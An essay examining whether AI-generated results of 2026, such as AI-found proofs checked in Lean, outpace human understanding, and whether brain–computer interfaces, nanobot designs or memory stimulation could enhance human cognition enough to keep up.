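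One person who studied all ten parts in turn would not need to trust anyone else, but she would forget the details of the first part long before she reached the last. She would have to rely on summaries, and then on summaries of summaries. If each summary covers seven items and each page counts as one item, five levels of summary are enough for 7⁵ = 16,807 pages. With a working memory of 125 items, two levels would be enough for 125² = 15,625 pages. She would lose less detail and be more likely to notice connections between distant parts. This assumes that the proof can be summarised well at every level, which may not be true of a proof made up of thousands of unrelated cases.

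A bigger memory might also have a drawback. Ruelle argues that mathematicians name concepts and look for structure partly because they can hold so little in mind. Someone who could take in all 15,000 pages at once would have less reason to look for the idea that makes most of them unnecessary.

### What an enhanced mind would gain

McGinn's argument implies that added mental capacity alone would not let us understand consciousness. In a footnote he says that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will still fail to solve the problem if they go on forming their concepts from perception and introspection. *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, an essay on McGinn in the London Review of Books, suggests that being insufficiently smart and being "smart in the wrong way" may be the same thing. The distinction matters for enhancement, because extra capacity helps only with the first.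 McGinn can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses, but nobody knows how to turn a human mind into one.

His argument does allow one way for an implant to extend what a person can understand. He holds that people cannot form the concept of a bat's experience of echolocation because they have never had that experience. If a device gave it to Molly, she would gain a concept that no one else can form, without becoming any cleverer.

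Chomsky thinks a "differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple. If so, a merger would have to change the structure of the mind, and engineers would need to know which structure to change. Chomsky says the mind's innate components still have to be mapped. Molly might also lose some abilities she already has, since he thinks every endowment makes some things possible and rules out others.

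If Deutsch is right, Molly already has the kind of mind she needs, and enhancing it would only save her time. He told Patel that people could use whatever technology makes computers faster than brains to speed up their own thinking. On Boudry and colleagues' argument, an implant would be one more tool for working around the mind's limits, and it would have to help her more than a good notebook and a few collaborators could.

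Some limits would apply to Molly whatever she became. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that every physical device that observes, predicts or remembers has certain limits, whatever the laws of physics. Even in a universe without chaos or quantum effects, no such device could predict the future without error. These results limit what a mind can know, but a mind can understand a process it cannot predict.

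A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch expects that if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain, his future self could understand anything. But he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him, any more than he could teach his kindergarten self how group theory relates to semiconductors. The comparison is good, but it also supports Deutsch's view, because the child did learn the subject by growing up and going to school.

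## Has AI already produced results that people cannot follow?

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that technology is already producing results that "exceed what we can understand for some tasks". He gives no example, though on the same page he lists AI's successes in games, radiology and drug discovery. He could mean that nobody understands these results yet, or that nobody ever could without a better brain, but only the second would support his case for merging.

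The AI-made mathematics of 2026 is a good test because mathematicians can be sure the results are true and have been frank about how much they understand.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements that matter for knowledge. In a proof, these are the steps that justify the theorem. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. She may overcome ordinary opacity by learning the missing elements, but essential opacity can end only if her nature changes, which is what Kurzweil proposes.

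Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque, because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. This raises the question of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities, which he called the anthropocentric predicament. He thought machines might one day do science without people, but he wrote about a "hybrid scenario" in which machines do part of the work and people still have to make sense of it, as is now the case in mathematics.

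His definition sets a high standard, and meeting it would not guarantee understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of data, and a person who had all of it would still have to find the temperature or the turbulence in it. People can also understand a process without meeting the standard, as a cook understands why a kettle boils without tracking its molecules.

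So people can sometimes understand a result even when the process that produced it is opaque to them. Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly, the opacity between the model and its results would disappear. People could then understand the results through a better argument, without the better brain that Kurzweil wants.

### Certainty without understanding

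The four-colour theorem was an early case. It says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a long list of cases and having a computer check them. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston, in a passage that the forum commenter jasonhong quotes, attributed this to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

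The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

Mathematicians now often use Lean, a programming language in which they can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for software to check. The software checks whether each step follows from earlier steps by the permitted rules. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is. Understanding a proof takes almost the opposite skill, because it means being able to leave out most of the steps, say which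 few ideas make the proof work, and tell what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped.

People still have to make sure that the software has checked the right thing. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed about AI-written proofs:

- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
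- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks the steps?

Only the first needs a person who understands the mathematics, and she has to understand the statement and its definitions but not the proof. Software can check the rest, and using several independently written checkers makes it very unlikely that a bug has caused them to accept an invalid proof.

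The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that an answer certified in this way does not really solve a mathematical problem, because a solution must include a proof that people can understand and use. That is partly a dispute over the word "solve". In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) gives a more practical reason to value human understanding. People who lack it cannot work out what they need to know, so they will not get far by asking an oracle questions.

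### An algorithm that people could simplify

In one case from October 2026, experts took a machine's discovery and improved on it.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the classic methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had barely improved on these methods, so researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower either exponent. They then used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

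*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend. The running-time exponent falls to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

This will not speed up anyone's computer. For a list of a million numbers, the ratio of the old step count to the new one is

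n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 ≈ 1.011,

so the saving is about 1 percent, even if the new method had no overheads. Almost all the value of the result is in what it teaches.

Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into one about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The matrices are long and thin, and only a small share of the entries in their product are needed, but the usual fast methods compute them all. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that serve only unneeded entries. Skipping operations this way would not work well with most fast methods, but it works with the algebraic identity that Coppersmith used. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities, without success.

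The researchers were therefore able to understand the idea, unlike a rat faced with prime numbers. They had the concepts but had not found the combination that worked. Once they had it, they also saw their field differently. Researchers had built up a web of translations between problems to show that if one was hard, so were the others. They could now use the same translations to extend the faster algorithm to dozens of problems.

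People may never know how Claude came to try that identity. But they can still understand the result, because the reasons for believing in the algorithm are in the algorithm and its proof.

### Proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the Euler equations describe flow without viscosity. Von Neumann had hoped that computers would give him a feeling for such flows. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

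In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations allow this. According to *Navier-Stokes*, an article on the weather site Tempo.com, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 to put it into Lean and check it. OpenAI also released a 166-page written version. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, remarked on how hard the proof was to understand.

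Torres reports that a month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. A mathematician who struggles through the 166 pages is studying a different argument from the one that the software checked.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on related problems with a lot of help from AI, and proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. In a post on September 8, Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the broad strategy, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each set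 of ripples until they dominate, and then the next set is added. It surely helped that Tao knew the field and that a human author could tell him which parts mattered. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent several weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable form, but events forced them to publish before they had finished.

By November they had gone further. In Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, three new results appear in order of how "digested" they were:

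1. *Blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force.* Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a proof that people can read, along with a Lean version.
2. *Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force.* People could technically read the paper, and the general strategy was clear. The authors use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof still needed proper writing up.
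3. *The generalized Riemann hypothesis.* There was only an enormous Lean file.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The hypothesis says that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If that is true, the number of primes up to any point stays close to mathematicians' estimates. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

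Alpöge announced his proof on November 20. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He released about 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours every day, would need about 16 years to read them all.

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof himself. He had chosen the approach, but Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. James Maynard of Oxford was almost certain the proof was correct but said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now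 the work on RH can begin."

Confirming the proof took one day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that by November 21 all 175,187 files had compiled without errors, that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independent checker had accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them. The Lean community certified the proof the same day.

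Understanding has come more slowly, but faster than the size of the file suggested. Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", and on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, it would take less than a month to read. The 17-million-line version was too long for any normal reader to get through, but nearly all of that length came from how Claude and Alpöge had written it and was not required by the theorem.

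Shortening the file does not explain the proof. Rubinstein has used three AI models to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It had 164 pages on November 21 and 265 a day later, and it still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report from December 1, describes one of the central ideas, which is that Alpöge and Claude construct highly divisible mathematical objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple version of that conflict, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot be smaller than 1,000, so a number that is both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 cannot be positive. A reader who understands this knows a small part of why the proof works but is still far from being able to use it.

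By then two projects had also produced accounts of more than 1,000 pages each, much of it written by AI. No independent person had reviewed either in full. The lack of review matters because of what happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript. An AI-written explanation can be clear and persuasive but wrong about how the proof works, and Lean will not detect the mistake.

Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge predicted that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately", in an announcement quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. On December 2, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reported that winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics,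 were starting to understand the argument. They could still get stuck, since Ruelle points out that some short theorems have only very long proofs, but nothing so far suggests that this is one of them.

Mathematicians also take a long time to read each other's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

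### A growing backlog

None of these results has proved inherently impossible for people to understand. Experts understood the 3SUM algorithm well enough to improve it, and the Euler proof went from a rough version with an outside force to a readable one without it in about ten weeks. The Riemann proof is only two weeks old. For single results, the record so far is consistent with people falling behind for a while and then catching up.

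For mathematics as a whole, the gap between what AI solves and what people understand is widening. Most of the 370-odd solutions in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that many of them had not yet gone through the strictest Lean checks, let alone been digested by people. If AI systems solved 370 problems a month and mathematicians could digest 50, the backlog would grow by 320 a month and reach 3,840 after a year. Digesting those proofs would take more than six years, even if every proof was within human reach.

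This backlog only partly supports Kurzweil's sentence, because people could clear it with more time. Campante expects it to make people who can explain what AI has done more valuable. AI can also speed up the explaining, as it did for Rubinstein, but someone then has to check the explanations.

Fewer people may be able to do that in future. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told the Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", which left young researchers little time to adapt. Young mathematicians learn to understand proofs largely by trying to find them. In a lecture in October, Tao said that optimizing problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". If he is right, people could fall further behind because fewer of them would have the training to read proofs, even if no proof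 became too hard for a human mind.

### Answers that come without a proof

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, even if it is badly written. People can shorten it, translate it and examine its steps. When an AI system marks a patch on a lung scan as cancer, it may give no reasons, or reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Doctors can learn that the system is reliable by comparing its past answers with what happened to the patients, but this doesn't tell them what in the scan led to its answer.

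Humphreys notes that scientific instruments have long raised a similar problem. Philosophers disagree about whether someone needs to know how an instrument works inside to know that its readings are accurate. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. People did eventually understand the drug, but only through new research, because its success did not show how it worked.

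Kurzweil's examples of radiology and drug discovery are of this kind, so they may fit his sentence better than the Riemann hypothesis does. But they support his case for merging less well. Connecting a radiologist's brain to the system that read the scan would help her understand the diagnosis only if the system contained an explanation she could grasp. If it contained only millions of numbers that happen to give the right answer, she could access them faster but would still not understand the diagnosis.

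## How are people supposed to merge with machines?

Nobody can yet connect a radiologist's brain to the system that reads her scans. Proposals for merging the two range from better software on her desk to a robot inside each of her brain cells.

### Vinge's projects

Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Engineers who start with a person can add to something that works, instead of having to work out "what we really are" and then build it from nothing.

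Most of the projects Vernor Vinge listed in 1993 kept the computer outside the skull. He wanted people and programs to search for solutions together, with human intuition guiding the search. He also suggested closer partnerships between artists and graphics software, chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and ways to reach networks without sitting at a desk. He thought decision-support software was too much like an oracle, and he wanted its users to guide the program as well as receive its answers. He hoped that networks would let a group work as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list. Much of this has happened. People now use the Internet on their phones, and they correct and redirect AI assistants in the middle of a task.

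Vinge was more cautious about direct links to the brain. A link of only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, he wrote, and surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely, because people are good at learning. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very exactly. Adding a fast new path to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggested giving the connection to animal embryos, so that each brain would develop around it. If people also need to grow up with the connection, it would not work for Molly, who was already an adult in 2004.

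His argument that amplification is easier holds up well for external tools, because people already use these through their eyes and hands. It is weaker for implants, because engineers still know too little about the brain to add a new faculty to it.

### A neocortex in the cloud

Kurzweil's plan depends on a theory of what the brain does. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, he called pattern recognition the brain's fundamental capability, because people think too slowly to analyse most situations logically. He is most interested in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does much of its higher-level work. He treats it as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, in which each level looks for patterns in the output of the level below. When someone reads, a low level might respond to pen strokes, the next to letters, the next to words, and a much higher one to irony.

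In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls a conversation that shows why extra levels might help. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, an AI pioneer, showed him the Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer. It could read printed letters but did badly when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that feeding its output into another similar layer, and repeating the process, would make the results more general. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea, but today's AI relies on it. Kurzweil wants to do something similar for people by simulating more layers of neurons in the cloud and connecting them to the upper levels of the neocortex.

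This is the closest he comes to explaining how a merger would improve understanding and not just fetch answers faster. But a new layer in a neural network begins with random connections and is useless until engineers have trained it on many examples. The cloud layers would have to learn what the signals in Molly's neocortex mean, and her brain would have to learn to use whatever came back. A training program can adjust every connection in an artificial network, but nobody can do that to a living brain. Even with perfect hardware, merging might take a long period of learning, as a new language does.

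For the hardware, Kurzweil relies on nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. They would travel through the bloodstream to the brain's capillaries, without surgery, and exchange signals with nearby neurons. In the interview he said he wanted brain and machine to connect in billions of places rather than through "one thin pipe". The same nanobots could block the signals from a person's senses and replace them with those of a virtual world. He said animal experiments had already shown that this was basically feasible, but 25 years later nobody has built such a robot.

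### A robot at every synapse

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) sets out in detail what such robots would have to do. The paper is sympathetic to Kurzweil. It opens with a quotation from him, and in his 2024 book he thanks Amara Angelica, one of its authors, as a member of his team.

Their design uses three kinds of robot. An "endoneurobot" about two microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across sits inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, where most of the cell's electrical pulses begin. A smaller "synaptobot" sits at each of about 240 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. "Gliabots" occupy the brain's supporting cells and help to relay data. The system would work as follows:

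1. Medical staff inject the robots into the bloodstream, which takes them to the brain's capillaries. Every neuron is within two or three cells of a capillary.
2. The robots cross the blood–brain barrier, the tightly joined cells that line those capillaries and keep most large molecules out. Researchers have found gaps of about half a micron in it, so most of the robots would have to squeeze or cut their way through. White blood cells, which are larger, manage to squeeze through the walls of blood vessels.
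3. Transport robots carry the synaptobots into the neurons in loads of 24. A trillion transporters making ten trips each can deliver all 240 trillion.
4. The synaptobots crawl along the neurons' branches at up to a micron per second, settle at the synapses and record every pulse that arrives.
5. The endoneurobots collect these recordings and pass them to a network of tiny optical fibres. Transmitters send the data on to a supercomputer, which communicates with the cloud.

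Martins and colleagues estimate that this would produce about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. They also mention a transatlantic cable that carries 160 trillion bits per second, so a single brain would fill

(5.52 × 10¹⁶) / (1.6 × 10¹⁴) = 345 such cables.

They would reduce the flow of data by selecting only what is relevant to a particular use, such as vision. That is sensible, but it would require identifying which of 240 trillion synapses matter to a given thought, which neuroscientists cannot do.

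Space is also tight. A full set of synaptobots would take up 120 cubic centimetres, about 9 percent of the brain, which is just under the 10 percent that Martins and colleagues accept as the safe limit. But the optical fibres take up another 30 cubic centimetres and the other resident robots nearly 2. If all of that has to fit in the brain, the total is about 11.5 percent. Martins and colleagues also consider using one synaptobot for every ten synapses, which would reduce the total to about 3 percent.

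None of the three robots exists, and neither does the factory that would build them from diamond-like material. Researchers have electrodes, and a flexible electronic mesh that they can inject through a needle a tenth of a millimetre wide. The mesh has stayed in brain tissue for a year without obvious scarring. Researchers have also used magnetic nanoparticles to influence electric fields deep inside the brains of mice. Martins and colleagues think that none of these techniques could scale up to an interface with the whole brain. In 2019 they thought the robots could conceivably be ready in 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. They concede that injecting facts into a brain may not produce understanding.

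### Musk's third layer

In Elon Musk's simpler picture, the brain is a limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, with a cortex above it that plans and reasons. He wants to add a digital layer on top that would work as closely with the cortex as the cortex does with the limbic system. He thinks phones and computers already form a digital layer, but the connection to them is too slow.

Real brains don't divide so neatly, and the picture leaves unclear what the new layer would do. Kurzweil's virtual neurons would continue the work of the neocortex, but Musk's digital layer could be a separate AI that thinks in its own way and has a very good connection to its owner.

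### What companies are building

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build that connection. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive one of its implants, who uses it to move a cursor with his mind. A robot places the implant's electrodes as close as possible to neurons in the brain, and software turns the neurons' firing into commands. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains the drawbacks. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and the most ambitious devices reach just a few millimetres into the brain. Going deeper risks more damage, and scar tissue weakens the signal over time. Surgeons therefore usually choose one region for one purpose, such as the motor cortex for moving a cursor, but Neuralink plans to put implants in several regions.

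Merge Labs wants to reach most of the brain without putting electrodes into it. Sam Altman co-founded the company, and in January 2026 it raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI, which he runs. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a belief among investors that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that he wants a device that helps people be more creative and "understand things better".

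Merge plans to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres through tissue. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that Merge would detect neural activity indirectly, from changes in blood flow. These changes lag neural activity by a second or so, which is slow compared with thought. Merge therefore also wants to put proteins into neurons that would make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. It has not said how it would deliver the proteins, but gene therapy is the likely method. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

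Sumner Norman, another co-founder, puts the resolution of ultrasound at a hundred microns. By Martins and colleagues' figures for the neocortex, a cube that wide contains about 44 neurons and 280,000 synapses. This is impressive for a method that could cover nearly the whole brain, but much coarser than a robot at every synapse. Most of what Merge needs also doesn't exist in a form doctors could use. For example, no gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Blania expects the work to take many years.

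According to Constantin (2026) in *The pieces are finally in place*, another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, using chips licensed from Butterfly Network.

Kurzweil joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026, and its approach is closest to his original idea. Oreskovic reports that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The nose may be a better route to the brain than the bloodstream, since at least 90 percent of nanoparticles injected into a vein end up elsewhere in the body. But the particles are not robots, since they would do no computing of their own and the cap would have to control them from outside. Subsense has raised $27 million, and its work is still preclinical. The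 cap it showed at the September event was a non-working mock-up.

These companies intend to help patients first and sell to healthy people later. Norman argues that restoring abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum", because the same devices could do both. That may be true of the hardware, but when Arbaugh moves a cursor, the implant detects an intention his brain can already form. A cloud neocortex would have to send his brain ideas it has never formed, and nobody knows what signals would do that. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* more modestly presents brain–computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to tell an AI what they want. Someone with such an interface could give orders faster, but she might understand the results no better than if she had typed the orders.

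### Replacing the brain

A more radical proposal is to replace the brain one part at a time. Engineers would build an electronic substitute for a damaged or slow region, connect it to the neighbouring regions and move on to the next. In his early interview, Kurzweil said this had already begun, citing cochlear implants and an implant for Parkinson's disease. Neither replaces part of the brain. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve when the inner ear has failed. The Parkinson's implant sends electrical pulses into surviving tissue without taking over the work of the dead neurons.

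In mind uploading, a scanner would record a brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy, and the original brain would no longer be needed. Both proposals require a model of how every part of the brain works, or at least a map so detailed that a computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour without anyone understanding how the brain works. Having such a model or map would not settle whether the person would survive either procedure.

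### How the forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil has forecast progress in machines much better than progress in brain science. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and AI did become very capable around then. But he had expected this to come largely from studying the brain, and the brain science needed for a merger did not develop in that time.

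The resolution of brain scans did not keep doubling every year. If a good hospital scanner in 2005 could resolve a cubic millimetre of brain, twenty yearly doublings would have reduced that to a cube about ten microns wide, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body. No scanner can show a living person's whole brain in that much detail, and the ultrasound that Merge hopes to use is ten times coarser in each direction.

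He also predicted that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Three years of the decade remain, but no such technology is close. This matters for the merger because his nanobots would need that kind of manufacturing.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His main evidence is that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. That is fast growth, but slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2005, which would have given a factor of about 260,000. Cheaper computing at either rate does not solve the problem of getting a signal across the blood–brain barrier.

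He now expects that within about a decade, simple brain–computer interfaces will affect daily life as much as smartphones do today. In the 2030s he expects people to connect the neocortex to the cloud, which would give them thousands of times the capacity of their biological brains, and many millions of times by 2045. Growing from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over 13 years at 16 months each. Unless people also spend much more on computing, the connection would have to be working by about 2032, but even Martins and colleagues did not expect their robots before 2039.

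Kurzweil's best reply is that superhuman AI will help to design the interfaces. What AI did in mathematics in 2026 is a reason to take this seriously. But testing an implant is much slower than checking a proof, which a computer can do in a day. The implant has to be tested in animals and then in patients, and doctors have to wait five years to learn whether it causes scarring after that long. A cloud neocortex in the 2030s therefore looks very unlikely. 2045 is harder to rule out, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up the rest of the work.

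## Could a brain implant make someone smarter?

Even if engineers build a fast connection to the brain by 2045, it may not improve the user's thinking. Many brain implants read out what their users already want to do, which helps people who cannot move or speak but doesn't change how well they think. To make someone smarter, a device would have to change what happens inside the brain. The trials that come closest use electrical stimulation to improve memory.

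### Reading out intentions

A speech implant records brain activity while a paralysed person tries to talk, and software turns the recordings into words. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe one system that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute and another that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute. Such an implant greatly helps someone who can neither speak nor type, but a healthy person could communicate faster by talking, since a comfortable pace for a lecture is about 160 words a minute.

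More recent work decodes gestures as well as speech. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface to record neural activity in three people with severe paralysis. Two of them used the implant to control an animated avatar that could speak and gesture for them at the same time. One, who had the nerve disease ALS, could choose from ten phrases and ten gestures, while the other, a stroke survivor, had five phrases and four gestures. 24tv.ua's *Пацієнт із паралічем зміг одночасно говорити й жестикулювати завдяки новому мозковому імплантату* reports accuracy of up to 100 percent for one participant and 75 percent for another.

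The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the study. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) calls the system the first to handle speech and gestures together and reports that wires still connect the implant to outside computers. The team plans to test a wireless version soon. It also wants a much larger vocabulary, according to NTV's *Beyin sinyallerinden dijital bedene* (2026).

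Avoiding surgery currently means giving up a lot of speed, at least with simple devices. Researchers measure the speed of pointing devices in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely targets conveys three bits. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people moving a cursor in two dimensions managed about 5 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with an interface that needs no implant.

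Decoding silent thought is harder than decoding attempted speech, partly because it is unclear which thoughts a person wants to express. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that recent systems can reconstruct some of the meaning of language that people hear or imagine. But a word may be active in someone's brain because she is reading it, holding it back, or considering it among several others. The system needs some way for her to confirm what she wants to say, and confirming takes up more of the time as decoders pick up more candidates.

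### Stimulating memory

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 such patients. Each patient studied lists of twelve nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many nouns as possible.

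In the first sessions the team only recorded. It then used the recordings to train a program for each patient to predict, while a word was on the screen, whether the patient would later remember it. The predictions were modestly accurate. Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that the same patient forgot, the program would rate the remembered word higher about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

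In later sessions, the program triggered half a second of stimulation whenever it predicted a less than even chance of recall. On other lists it made the same predictions but gave no stimulation, so the team could compare words that the patients seemed equally likely to forget. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recall by 15 percent relative to the untreated words. Stimulating other areas did not improve recall.

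Before any stimulation, these patients remembered about 26 percent of the words, or roughly three out of twelve. Even if the 15 percent gain applied to every word, it would add only about one word for every two lists.

Later work has narrowed down when this helps. In a trial with 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* found an improvement specifically when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* reports that the benefit also depends on stimulating when the brain is about to fail, rather than at random moments.

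That dependence suggests that the stimulation cannot improve the patient's memory beyond what her brain can already do. It corrects lapses, so if it corrected every one, she would always remember as well as she now does at her best. This would still be valuable, especially for someone with a failing memory.

Another approach tries to supply the content of a memory rather than just a nudge. It targets the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories. A computer model learns from recordings of a patient's brain how activity in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, leads to activity in the next, CA1, when a memory forms successfully. Electrodes then deliver the pattern the model predicts. Researchers first used the method in rodents and monkeys, as *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* describes.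 Hampson and colleagues tried it in people in 2018.

The most useful control in this work is stimulation with the wrong pattern. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, patterns from the patient's own successful trials worked better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, so the electricity alone does not explain the benefit.

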